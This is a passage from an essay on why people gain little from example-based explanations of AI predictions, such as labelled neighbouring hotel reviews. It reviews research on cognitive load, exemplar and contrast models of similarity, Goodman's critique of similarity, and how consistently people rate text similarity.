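On this account, "burden" can also mean two different things. People may be unable to compare three texts accurately because their working memory is too small, or they may be able to but think it isn't worth the effort. Higher pay should help only in the second case, because it can't enlarge working memory. The effect of the bonus suggests that unwillingness to make the effort explains at least part of the overreliance in mazes. Repeating the hotel review experiment with a much larger bonus would show whether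 the same is true of texts.

Unlike a path through a wall in a maze, which proves that the suggestion is wrong, a similar review labeled "genuine" proves nothing about the new case, even if someone reads it very carefully. Examples that are easier to read might therefore encourage people to read them without reducing overreliance.

### Shortcuts that avoid the reading

People who don't want to read the examples can still use their labels. Cau and Spano expected participants to accept a loan if the model had accepted most of the similar ones, instead of analyzing each case. With three hotel reviews as examples, a reader who counted labels would read three words instead of 450.

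Counting the neighbours' labels is a poor way to check the model, though it can be a good way to get the right answer, and is how a nearest-neighbour classifier works. Cases that are close together in the model's representation tend to get the same prediction, so the neighbours' labels will usually match the model's prediction whether it is right or wrong. If the screen shows the model's predictions for the neighbours, as Cau and Spano's did, counting those three predictions adds little information to the original one.

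Lai and Tan blocked this shortcut by always showing one example of each kind. Their workers could still match reviews by overall tone, read only the first lines, or ignore the examples and guess. Workers who saw the model's prediction could simply accept it, which was even easier.

### Why solved examples help students

Research on cognitive load also provides the best reason to doubt that examples are a burden. Students new to a subject learn more from studying solved problems than from solving equivalent problems themselves, a result known as the worked-example effect. Chen, Paas and Sweller explain it by element interactivity. A novice solving an equation has to keep its current state and the goal in mind while searching for a useful step. A worked example supplies the correct steps, so the student can concentrate on one at a time. If examples lower the load for students, they might do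 the same for people checking a model's decisions.

A worked example in algebra shows every step from the problem to the answer, whereas a labelled hotel review gives only the problem and the answer. Readers have to work out for themselves what makes the review deceptive. A review with notes explaining which details suggest a fake, and why, would be closer to a worked example.

Studying a worked example also replaces harder work, because a student without one must search for a solution by trial and error. A person without similar reviews has only one text to judge and can guess or follow the model, whereas reading the reviews adds to that task. Students also study worked examples to solve later problems, so they can spread the effort of studying one over many problems. In Lai and Tan's experiment, every new case came with two new examples, and after the practice reviews the workers never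 learned whether their answers were right.

Students who already know the method benefit less from worked examples, and can even do worse with them, because they can retrieve the steps from memory. An experienced investigator of fake reviews might also benefit less from examples, because an investigator who knows the cues can look for them directly in the new case. But the same knowledge would make comparing reviews easier, because the investigator would know which details to match.

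## If people naturally reason from examples, why are shown examples hard to use?

Advocates of example-based explanations argue that people already think in examples, and psychologists have found a good deal of evidence for this. People often seem to categorize things by comparing them with cases they remember. If that comes easily, it is odd that Lai and Tan's workers benefited so little from seeing two similar hotel reviews.

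### Classifying by similarity to remembered cases

In the 1970s many psychologists thought that people learn a category by forming an average of its members, then compare new items with that average. One reason was that people classify the average pattern, which they have never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that memories of individual cases, called exemplars, could explain this without a stored average. In four experiments with geometric shapes and simple drawings of faces, their theory predicted people's choices better than theories that add up the evidence from each feature separately.

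According to Medin and Schaffer, the probability that someone puts a new item in a category equals that category's share of the total similarity:

P(genuine) = similarity to all genuine cases ÷ similarity to all cases.

Robert Nosofsky extended the theory in 1986 to features that vary continuously, such as size, and Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, used the same framework to explain how people recognise items they have seen before. In this version, similarity falls exponentially with distance:

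similarity = exp(−c × distance).

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and c sets how steeply similarity falls as distance grows. When the distance is a sum of differences on separate features, this is the same as multiplying the similarities on each feature, which is Medin and Schaffer's original rule. One large difference can then outweigh many likenesses. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which looks human in many ways but nobody takes for a person.

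Suppose a reader sees one genuine review at distance 1 from the new case and one deceptive review at distance 2, with c = 1. The similarities are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(−2) = 0.14, so the probability of answering "genuine" is 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.14) = 0.73. If the reader misjudges the distances as 1.6 and 1.4, the similarities become 0.20 and 0.25, and the probability falls to 0.45. The reader now leans towards "deceptive", although each estimate was off by only 0.6.

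With one example of each kind, only the gap between the two distances matters, as a little algebra shows:

P(genuine) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−c × (distance to deceptive − distance to genuine))).

A reader who overestimates both distances by 0.6 still arrives at 0.73. The answer changes when the errors differ, for instance when the genuine review describes a different kind of trip and so seems further away than it is.

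In Medin and Schaffer's theory, a new item acts as a cue that brings similar cases to mind, so people need not search for them deliberately or work through such sums. Medin and Schaffer even considered the possibility that people rely only on the first case they recall. But someone looking at three reviews on a screen has to find the similarities by reading.

### Telling similarity from rules

People can also judge by rules. *Neural substrates of similarity and rule-based strategies in judgment* (von Helversen, Karlsson and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a doctor choosing a dose. The doctor could recall similar patients and the doses they needed, or apply a rule such as giving a high dose to anyone with severe symptoms who is not in a risk group.

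The two strategies often give the same answer, so experimenters look for cases where they differ. In one of von Helversen and colleagues' tasks, participants learned the doses for six imaginary patients, each described by six symptoms. They then saw a new patient with three symptoms that raised the required dose. A rule that counted such symptoms gave 209 milligrams. The similarity strategy gave 227, because that was the dose for a patient in the training set who differed from the new one in only one symptom. The correct dose was 213, so the rule was closer in this case.

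Von Helversen and colleagues taught 23 people both a similarity strategy and a rule, and scanned their brains while they switched between the two. In the 18 people analysed, the similarity strategy produced relatively more activity in regions the researchers link to retrieving memories and directing attention, while the rule produced relatively more in regions they link to cognitive control and combining information. This supports the idea that the strategies differ, but brain activity doesn't show which one people find easier.

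Researchers can also detect the use of examples from eye movements, because people who recall something tend to look at the place where they saw it. In *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments*, Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) had 48 students learn four geometric figures, each paired with a number and shown in its own corner of the screen. The students then saw a new figure for less than half a second on average and estimated its number while the corners stayed blank. Seitz and colleagues used the answers to estimate how much each student relied on similarity, and compared this with where the student looked.

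Students who relied more on similarity spent more time looking at the empty corners, though the correlation was modest (0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1). The 16 students who relied mainly on similarity looked at a corner in 55 percent of trials, compared with 31 percent for the other 32. When they looked, they usually looked at only one corner, often the one belonging to the figure most like the new one. The two groups' average errors, 1.9 and 1.7 points on a 30-point scale, did not differ reliably.

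The study supports part of the argument for examples, since people do seem to consult particular remembered cases and pick relevant ones. But two-thirds of the students relied more on a rule, even though Seitz and colleagues had designed the task to favour similarity. The students also knew the four figures well by then. On average, they had needed six rounds of practice to learn the corners and seven to learn the numbers.

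### When extra load pushes people towards examples

In *Deliberation's Blindsight*, Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2013) found that people compare cases more when they have something else on their minds. If comparing cases used a lot of working memory, they should do it less. The experiments also appear in *Pillars of judgment* (Hoffmann, 2014), a dissertation on how people choose between rules and similarity.

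In the first experiment, 90 people learned to estimate how many small creatures various cartoon figures could catch. The figures differed in five features, such as hair and ears, and the effects of these features multiplied, so adding them up gave poor predictions. People practised on 16 figures and learned the right answer after each attempt. While practising, one group had to remember two letters at a time, another four, and a third none. Everyone then judged the old figures and 16 new ones, this time without having to remember any letters.

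People who had practised under load estimated the new figures more accurately. The typical error fell from 12.9 with no letters to 10.6 with two and 9.3 with four. Hoffmann and colleagues then checked which strategy best matched each person's answers. Without load, rules and similarity each matched 43 percent of people. With four letters, similarity matched 60 percent and rules only 7 percent, and this shift statistically accounted for the better estimates. The remaining third matched neither strategy, and their answers were closer to what they would have been if they had given every figure the same number. Load therefore pushed many people towards remembered cases but also left more people without a recognisable strategy.

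Relying on similarity helped because it suited the task. A second experiment, with 60 people, used a task suited to a rule, because the effects of four features simply added up. Load again moved people towards similarity, though the change was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). This time, people who relied more on similarity judged new figures less accurately. Load did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because the shift towards similarity was small.

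Detecting fake reviews may resemble the second task, since Lai and Tan's classifier does well by adding up word weights. A person who compared whole reviews perfectly might still do worse than one who knew a few good cues. But the comparison with a four-feature rule is loose, because nobody could apply the classifier's full list of weights from memory.

These experiments contradict the claim that judging by similarity always takes a lot of mental effort. They are weaker evidence that *shown* examples are easy to use, because people were under load during practice and already had the examples in memory by the time of the test. Another study in Hoffmann's dissertation found that people with a larger working memory did better on a task suited to rules, while people with better episodic memory, which stores particular experiences, did better on a task suited to similarity. A good memory for past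 cases is of little use to someone reading two hotel reviews for the first time.

### When extra load pushes people away from examples

In *Is Overall Similarity Classification Less Effortful Than Single-Dimension Classification?*, Wills, Milton and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to an example-based explanation. They placed two drawings of boats at the top of the screen, one for each category, and a new boat below them. The boats differed in flag, sail, porthole and hull length. All three drawings stayed visible while participants decided which category the new boat belonged to.

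Participants could choose the example that shared more features with the new boat or go by a single feature, such as the flag, and neither choice was wrong. Some of the 36 participants also had to listen to a stream of numbers and count the even ones. People sorted by overall similarity in 41 percent of blocks of ten boats when they didn't have to count, but in only 2 percent when they did. While counting, they sorted by a single feature in 91 percent of blocks.

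The table compares these results with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. The first two rows are counts of people and the last three are counts of blocks, so the direction of each change matters more than its size.

| Experiment | When the load came | Used similarity without load | Used similarity with load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, effects multiply | During practice | 43% | 60% |
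| Hoffmann and colleagues, effects add up | During practice | 30% | 47% |
| Wills and colleagues, examples vanish before the new item | During judgment | 63% | 14% |
| Wills and colleagues, same, with the new item shown for 0.3 seconds | During judgment | 38% | 9% |
| Wills and colleagues, examples stay visible | During judgment | 41% | 2% |

Other results agree with the lower rows. Milton, Longmore and Wills found in *Processes of Overall Similarity Sorting in Free Classification* that time pressure or a memory load could reduce sorting by overall similarity. Wills and colleagues also found that telling people to be meticulous raised such sorting from 36 to 75 percent of blocks. *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* reports that, with sounds instead of pictures, a memory load made people less accurate whether a simple rule worked or they had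 to combine several features.

The two sets of results are compatible if judging by similarity is easier than some alternatives and harder than others. Wills and colleagues distinguish finding a rule from applying one. Hoffmann and colleagues' participants had to work out how much each of four or five features mattered, which is hard to do while remembering letters, so relying on remembered figures was easier. The people sorting boats could pick any feature and stick to it, which was easier than checking four features against two examples.

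Readers of hotel reviews are probably more like the people sorting boats, because they too have the examples in front of them and can use shortcuts that are much easier than a full comparison. The boat experiment can't show whether cognitive load makes such readers less accurate, because it measured only how people chose to sort.

### How shown examples differ from remembered ones

People have to compare shown examples on the spot, which takes effort. In a direct test with pictures, Wills and colleagues found that people largely stop comparing when they are busy. They suggest that practice eventually replaces the effort with quick recall of earlier cases. In another of their experiments, people who sorted by overall similarity in the first block had a larger working memory than those who used a single feature, but the difference disappeared in later blocks. Those participants saw the same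 two examples throughout, whereas Lai and Tan's workers got two new examples with every review and so may never have got past the effortful stage. No experiment has tested this explanation with texts.

Shown examples are also usually unfamiliar. In *The effect of pre-exposure on overall similarity categorization*, Milton, McLaren and colleagues (2019) found that people who had already encountered the items sorted more by overall similarity. This suggests that a designer could make examples easier to use by first teaching readers a small set of labelled reviews and then drawing every explanation from that set. However, a small set will often lack a close match for the new case.

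People also do not choose the examples they are shown. When they recall a case, they select it by their own sense of similarity, whereas a designer usually selects examples by their distance in a model's representation. The butterfly experiment by Liu and colleagues tested part of this difference and found that neighbours matched to human judgments of similarity helped most. But it did not include examples that people had picked themselves, so it does not show whether choosing them helps.

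An explanation also contains only a few examples, whereas in Nosofsky's theory, as his home page describes it, people store many. With more examples, a single mistake matters less. Suppose a person remembers ten genuine reviews at distance 1 and ten deceptive ones at distance 2, but misjudges one genuine review as 1.6 away and one deceptive review as 1.4 away. The probability of answering "genuine" falls only from 0.73 to 0.71. With one example of each kind, the same mistakes would make "deceptive" the more likely answer. This follows from the formula, but none of these experiments tested it by varying the number of examples on the screen. The eye-tracking results also give some reason to doubt it, because when people often consult a single remembered case, the others do little to offset a mistake about it.

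Finally, many shown examples are texts, which have no fixed list of attributes. The formula uses a distance, which can only be measured between features. Psychologists choose the features when they design their experiments, with two in Seitz and colleagues' study, four in the boat experiment and six for the imaginary patients. Readers of hotel reviews have to find their own. The same feature can look different in two texts, as when one guest complains of a rude receptionist and another of a long wait for breakfast. Wills and colleagues caution that their results might not hold for categories whose features vary like this, and give the example of singing, which birds and people do differently. Finding the features probably adds to the effort, but this is an inference from experiments with pictures and short lists.

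## What makes two cases similar?

After readers find the features of two hotel reviews, they must still decide which of the many shared features should count. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we learn almost nothing from calling two things similar until someone makes that decision.

### Any two things are alike in some way

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Goodman points out that any two things share some property and that no two things share all their properties. A definition of similarity that required only one shared property would therefore include every pair of things, and one that required them to share every property would include none.

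Counting shared properties also fails to show which cases are similar. Suppose a property is just a class of things, so that being red means belonging to the class of red things. Among three reviews A, B and C, A and B share exactly two classes, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. A and C also share two, as do B and C. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so by this count every pair is equally similar.

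Goodman argues that counting only the important properties does not settle whether two things are similar, because importance changes with the person and the purpose. At an airport check-in, a bystander may compare bags by size and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Specifying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary, since "these reviews are similar in that both mention a husband" just means that both mention a husband.

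The same objection applies to the idea behind example-based explanations, that similar cases tend to have similar outcomes. Goodman plots a few data points on a graph and asks where the next one will fall. Wherever it falls, it will lie on some curve that also passes through the earlier points, so it will resemble them in that way. Likewise, a new review will resemble both the genuine and the deceptive example in some respect, whichever label is right.

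He thought people could keep using the word, and that everyday talk of similarity works well enough when the context makes clear in what respect things are similar. But two labelled reviews on a screen may not supply that context.

### Comparing things helps to fix the respect

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, agree that things are similar only in particular respects, but argue that comparing two things helps determine what those respects are. They asked 24 students to list similarities and differences between pairs of drawings. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as a shape that could be seen as having three prongs or four. Each student saw that shape beside a figure that clearly had three prongs or one that clearly had four. On average, the descriptions of an ambiguous drawing matched its partner 15.75 times and the other reading 4.86 times.

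Comparison can even change which of two things seems closer to a third. In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words from 1 to 9. When the words came in separate pairs, they rated "sunrise" as more similar to "sunbeam" (5.2) than to "sunset" (4.6). When all three words appeared together, they rated "sunset" as more similar (6.4, against 5.7 for "sunbeam"). Medin and colleagues suggest that two opposites on their own draw attention to how they differ, while adding a third word draws attention to what they share. Only four of the 38 sets of words showed a full reversal like this.

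These results are a good answer to the charge that similarity is empty, because people's judgements vary in fairly regular ways. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) also concludes that the critique has valuable insights but does not justify dismissing similarity. According to *The role of similarity in categorization*, similarity is constrained enough to at least partly explain many categories.

Comparing two cases need not lead a reader to the respect that matters for the label. The students with the drawings could settle on three prongs or four, and neither was wrong. A hotel review does have a correct label, but a reader can't learn what determines it just by comparing reviews. The most noticeable respect, such as a shared negative tone, may have little to do with the label. Medin and colleagues concede that, to the extent that people's goals and beliefs fix the respects, the explanatory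 power lies in those goals and beliefs.

In an experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips, people imagined an object three inches across. They judged it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas vary more in size. They could overrule similarity because they knew about coins and pizzas, but most readers know much less about how fake reviews vary.

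### Tversky's contrast model

The Euclidean distance that designers use to pick nearest neighbours is the same in both directions. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that human judgements are. His contrast model treats each thing as a set of features and scores similarity as follows:

similarity of a to b = θ × common − α × (only in a) − β × (only in b).

"Common" is the total weight of the features that a and b share. Each of the other two terms is the total weight of the features that one case has but the other lacks. More noticeable features have larger weights. The numbers θ, α and β set how much each term counts.

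Suppose a short review has three features, a long one has eight, and they share two. The short review then has one feature of its own and the long one has six. If every feature has a weight of 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the scores are:

- short to long: 2 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = 0
- long to short: 2 − 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = −3

The scores differ because α is larger than β. Tversky assumed that when people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so the features that only a has count more heavily against the match.

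He tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries, each with one more prominent country. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students each rated how similar the countries were, and the second group saw each pair in the reverse order. On average, the ratings were higher when the more prominent country came second.

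The effect on ratings has been hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, found no reliable asymmetry in two experiments, one of which included some of the same countries. They found a small one, 4.22 against 3.97 on a nine-point scale, only when each person rated both directions one after the other. The direction of comparison therefore probably makes little difference to someone reading reviews, especially if the screen doesn't specify a direction.

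Length could matter even without asymmetry. If α and β are both 0.5, the short and long reviews score 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.5 in either direction. An example with three features, two of them shared, would score 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 against the short review. Under the model, a long example will therefore seem less similar than a short one that has as much in common with the new case. This could have affected Lai and Tan's workers, whose examples could be much longer than the new case.

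The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Tversky argued that people give more weight to common features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. In one group, 67 percent said West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In another group, 70 percent said the two Germanys were the more *different* pair. Someone who looks for similarities between an example and the new case may therefore reach a different verdict from someone who looks for differences.

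The model works well when people already know the relevant features. Tversky had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles, such as a bus and a sled, and used the lists to predict similarity ratings from 48 other people. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.87. But he acknowledged that people must select a limited set of relevant features from everything they know before the formula applies. *On the similarity of features* objects that people identify features by judging similarity in the first place, so nobody can fix the list in advance. Goodman's problem therefore arises earlier, when people select the features.

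### The other examples on the screen

Tversky also found that people's choice of the most similar item depends on the other options. He asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed one of the three between groups.

| Options | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
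| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

He proposed that a feature gains weight when it helps sort the things being compared. With Poland on the list, the countries divide naturally into communist and non-communist, so Austria belongs with Sweden. If Norway replaces Poland, they divide by location, and Austria belongs with Hungary.

A simpler explanation is that similar options split the vote. Suppose everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary. Replacing Poland with Norway would then lower Sweden's share from 49 to 23 percent and raise Hungary's from 36 to 51 percent without changing anyone's view of which countries are alike. That leaves only nine percentage points to explain for each country, or about three students out of 35.

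Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations by asking people to rank all the options as well as choose one. Someone who ranks Norway first can still rank Sweden above Hungary, so vote splitting no longer matters. Across four studies with faces and countries, people's choices shifted in the direction Tversky had reported, though by less. In the rankings, the overall effect was only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25. One of the face studies still found an effect, so it may exist for features people can see directly.

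But vote splitting can't explain changes in ratings, because a person can give two options the same high rating. The "sunrise" experiment used ratings, and Tversky found that people rated neighbouring countries as more alike when the list mixed European pairs with American ones. The other items in view probably affect similarity judgements, but less than the figures for Austria suggest.

On the screen with the complaint about the Omni, the deceptive example was another complaint and the genuine one was cheerful. The two examples differ most obviously in tone, so a reader may classify the new review by tone. If both examples had been complaints, the reader would have had to choose between them by something other than tone.

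### Surface and structure

The contrast model adds up shared features without regard to how they fit together. The psychologist Dedre Gentner and her colleagues argue that people also match the parts of two cases that play the same role, a process called structural alignment. Medin and colleagues explain that this process depends on the difference between attributes and relations. An attribute describes one thing, as in "the room is small", while a relation connects at least two, as in "the room is smaller than the one in the photograph". When someone compares an atom to the solar system, electrons correspond to planets because both revolve around something more massive, even though they look nothing alike.

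Two cases are similar on the surface if they are alike in topic, wording or other visible details, and structurally similar if the relations within each case are alike. A five-year-old who hears that a cloud is like a sponge typically explains that both are round and fluffy, which is a surface similarity. An adult typically says that both hold water and release it later, which is a structural similarity.

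Comparing two cases can itself draw attention to their structure. Arthur Markman and Gentner showed people two scenes, one of a woman receiving something and one of a woman giving something to a squirrel. The experimenter pointed to the woman in one scene and asked what went with her in the other. People were far more likely to match by role, for instance by pairing the woman who receives something with the squirrel, if they had first judged how similar the scenes were.

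This is encouraging for example-based explanations, but people could see the roles in these pictures at a glance, while readers of text have to work them out. Medin and colleagues cite evidence that shared attributes become available earlier in a comparison than shared relations, so a reader who skims is likely to find mostly surface similarities. Shared words can also mislead when they describe different things. "Small" may describe the room in one review and the bill in another.

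Surface similarity is often enough to sort texts by topic, but some tasks depend entirely on structure, as with Su and colleagues' sentence pairs about packages and blue tongues.

### What novices notice

In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested whether people would use a story to solve a problem with the same structure. People read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The same plan works, because weak rays from several directions can meet at the tumour. Many people did not use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help.

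An example displayed beside a new case already provides such a hint, so the reader doesn't have to recall the example unprompted. The reader still has to work out how the two cases correspond, which is harder to get right with hotel reviews. Someone who thinks of the converging rays can see why they would work, but a reader who transfers the label "deceptive" from one review to another has no similar way to check it.

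Knowledge of the subject affects which similarities people notice. Medin and colleagues report that, in a study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), novices tended to classify physics problems by surface features and experts by underlying principles. A novice might group two problems because both involve a ramp, while a physicist might group one of them with a problem about a spring because conservation of energy solves both. The ramp is a real similarity, but it is of little use in solving the problems.

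Most readers of hotel reviews are novices at detecting fakes. To judge whether an example is similar in a way that matters, they need to know what distinguishes fake reviews from genuine ones, yet this is often what the examples were meant to teach them.

The problem is less serious when cases that are similar on the surface happen to share a label. Medin and colleagues give the example of someone who is careful around an unfamiliar snake because it looks like a rattlesnake, which is a sensible guess for a person who knows little about snakes. Comparing pictures of butterflies and moths can work the same way. Fake reviews are close to the worst case, because Ott and colleagues paid people to make them sound real.

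### Can contrasting examples reveal the respect?

Readers may learn something from several examples together that they can't learn from one. In an experiment that Medin and colleagues describe, one group of people judged Doberman pinschers to be more like raccoons than like sharks. Another group were asked whether a Doberman belonged with a boar, a lion and a shark or with a boar, a lion and a raccoon, and they favoured the set with the shark, probably because they noticed that the boar, the lion and the shark are all ferocious when they saw them together. Gick and Holyoak similarly found that people who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to apply it than people who read only one.

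In both cases, people saw several examples of the same kind and could look for what the examples had in common. Each of Lai and Tan's screens showed only one example of each kind, so readers could do this only by remembering examples from earlier screens.

Examples with different labels can also be informative if they are otherwise alike. Markman and Gentner found that people list about as many differences for similar pairs as for dissimilar ones, but that the kind of difference changes. For hotels and motels, people mention how long guests usually stay. For motels and hammers, they say that you can sleep in one and not the other. A genuine and a fake five-star review of the same hotel would be more like hotels and motels, and a reader could notice that one describes the bathroom while the other keeps naming the city.

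However, one pair of reviews will usually differ in many ways. Suppose ten respects could explain the labels, but only one is right. The right one fits every pair, while each of the nine wrong ones fits any given pair half the time by chance. An average of 4.5 wrong respects would still fit after one pair, and 9 ÷ 2⁴, or about 0.6, after four, so a careful reader could find the right one fairly quickly.

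Each of Lai and Tan's workers saw 20 labelled pairs, far more than this calculation requires, and still gained little. Many probably didn't read them closely, and the pairs were not matched to each other. The cues to deception are also much less reliable than the calculation assumes. Real guests sometimes name the city repeatedly and some fakes describe the bathroom, so a reader who drops a respect after one exception will soon drop the useful ones. A reader who allows for exceptions needs many more pairs and has to remember, from one screen to the next, how often each respect has held.

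## How consistently do people judge the similarity of texts?

A reader who compares two hotel reviews has to decide which similarities matter, and another reader may decide differently. Similarity judgements can fail in three ways. Readers may disagree with each other, the same reader may give different answers at different times, or readers may all agree on an answer that is unrelated to the label. Most of the evidence comes from language technology, where researchers collect people's ratings to test whether software can reproduce them.

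### Agreement on single sentences

From 2012 to 2017, researchers held a yearly contest in which programs had to predict how close in meaning people would find two sentences. For the first contest, described in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) had crowd workers rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 and defined each score. A pair scores 5 if both sentences mean the same thing, 4 if only unimportant details differ, and 3 if important information differs or is missing. Sentences that share some details score 2, those that share only a topic score 1, and unrelated ones score 0. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of each score. Its example of a 4 pairs "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" with "Two boys are playing a video game", so the rater has to decide that the couch is unimportant.

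People agree well when judging how similar two texts are. Agirre and colleagues each scored the same 200 pairs, and any two people's scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.87, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They then collected five crowd ratings for each pair and used the average as the correct score. The conditions favoured agreement, since workers first had to pass a test with six examples, and the researchers dropped anyone whose scores correlated with their own at less than 0.5.

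Even so, workers took 115 seconds to score a batch of five pairs, or 23 seconds a pair. That year's sentences averaged about 11 words, so reading two takes less than six seconds. Some workers may have paused, and picking a score takes a moment, but comparing the sentences seems to have taken longer than reading them.

An average score hides how much the raters disagreed. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, asked 15 PhD-level researchers to rate some of the contest's pairs again and kept every answer. All 15 gave between 4.5 and 5 to two headlines about Kenya's Supreme Court that differed only in an abbreviation. But when one sentence had someone grating a carrot and the other had a woman grating "an orange food", the scores ranged from 0.5 to 4.5. In another pair, one sentence had a man carrying a canoe with a dog and the other had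 a dog carrying a man in a canoe, and the scores ranged from 0 to 3.5. The canoe sentences share nearly all their words but swap the roles, so raters had to weigh surface similarity against structural similarity.

Wang and colleagues also had four trained annotators rate 14,951 pairs of Chinese sentences. For 40.5 percent of the pairs, the standard deviation of the four scores was above half a point. The share is probably lower in ordinary text, because the researchers had looked for ambiguous pairs. They asked 15 more people to rate the contentious pairs, and the disagreement remained. Raters' scores correlated at 0.72 on these pairs, compared with 0.91 on the rest. For about 11 percent of the contentious pairs in one test, the scores fell into two separate clusters, so the average could be a score that few raters would have given.

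Readers should therefore have no trouble recognizing a new review that repeats a known fake with a few words changed. Texts in the middle of the similarity scale are harder to judge, and this is true of more than sentences. *SHOE* (2026), which collected similarity ratings for descriptions of people interacting with objects, also found strong agreement at both ends of the scale and more varied scores in between. Some of its raters were stricter than others. That kind of disagreement doesn't matter when a reader only has to pick the closer of two examples, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still put them in the same order.

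### Longer texts

Lee, Pincombe and Welsh (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Models of Text Document Similarity*, had 83 students rate the similarity of 50 news stories, each 51 to 126 words long. Each of the 1,225 possible pairs received 8 to 12 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. One randomly chosen rating of each pair correlated at 0.605 with the average of that pair's other ratings. But ratings differed from their pair's average by only 0.46 points on average, and Lee and colleagues concluded that judgements did not vary significantly between people.

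That small difference is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the stories had little to do with each other and 64 percent of all ratings were "one". The average rating was about 1.64, so a student who answered "one" every time without reading the stories would have been off by only about 0.64 points on average.

In *Human Assessments of Document Similarity*, Westerman, Cribbin and Collins (2010) used sets of eight texts on a single subject, so fewer pairs were easy to judge. Each person rated all 28 pairs in one set without being told what should count as similar. Twelve students rated each set of newspaper articles, and 18 psychology students and staff rated each set of research abstracts. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

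| Texts | Typical length in words | Correlation between two people | Correlation between one person and the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest sentences, rated by researchers | 11 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.87–0.89 |
| News stories on many subjects | 51–126 | – | 0.61 |
| Articles on risks to journalists | 291 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Articles on commercial piracy | 298 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Abstracts on schizophrenia | 193 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
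| Abstracts on working memory | 182 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

People agreed much less about the longer texts, but the studies also differed in other ways. The abstracts were shorter than the newspaper articles and still produced less agreement, probably because they were technical. The contest also defined its scale, unlike Westerman and colleagues. Correlations also tend to be lower when all the pairs are about equally similar, since small differences of opinion then change the order. Bär, Zesch and Gurevych (2011), in *A Reflective View on Text Similarity*, picked 50 of Lee and colleagues' pairs that covered the scale evenly. Three new raters' scores correlated with the old averages at 0.83, 0.65 and 0.85, compared with 0.605 for single ratings in the full collection.

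A screen of hotel reviews has most of the features that lowered agreement. The texts are a paragraph or more long, they all concern the same subject, and the reader gets no criteria for judging similarity. Westerman and colleagues found that people agreed fairly well on pairs they considered very different, but generally only weakly on the many pairs in the middle. Showing nearest neighbours removes the very different texts and leaves readers with comparisons that people tend to disagree on.

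### Why averages agree better than individuals

Suppose every rating combines a view that all raters share with a personal deviation, and that one person's deviations are unrelated to another's. Averaging keeps the shared part and cancels most of the deviations. If two individuals correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k people correlate at

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For the abstracts on working memory, the correlation between two individuals' ratings (r) was only 0.14, but the average ratings of two groups of 18 people would correlate at 2.52 ÷ 3.38, or about 0.75.

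Comparing one person with the average of k others gives a figure in between:

r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)).

This calculation gives 0.32 for the abstracts on working memory and 0.69 for the articles on journalists, close to the 0.33 and 0.70 that Westerman and colleagues measured. Applied in reverse to Lee and colleagues' study, with nine other ratings per pair, it suggests that two students' ratings would have correlated at only about 0.42. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), a collection of similarity ratings for pairs of words, uses both measures of agreement and notes that comparing a rater with the average typically gives the higher figure.

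The same arithmetic applies to the claim by Bär and colleagues that similarity judgements are stable. They had new people rate 30 pairs of sentences from an older study, and the new average ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.91. For the 50 pairs of news stories, the correlation was 0.88. These results show that a group's average rating is stable, but they don't show how consistently the individual reader of an explanation would judge similarity.

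In one part of the 2017 contest, a single graduate student scored every pair, so the scores were not averages. *CompiLIG at SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017) compares its programs' scores with the contest's human scores and with the team's own ratings of 120 pairs. Switching between the two sets of human ratings changed the correlation by about 1.3 percentage points on pairs with averaged scores and by about 30 on the student's pairs. The student's pairs were also harder to judge, because they were translations with subtle errors.

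### Naming the respect

Readers can agree about every detail and still disagree overall. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, describe a general similarity rating as a weighted sum:

similarity = w₁ × similarity in respect 1 + w₂ × similarity in respect 2 + …

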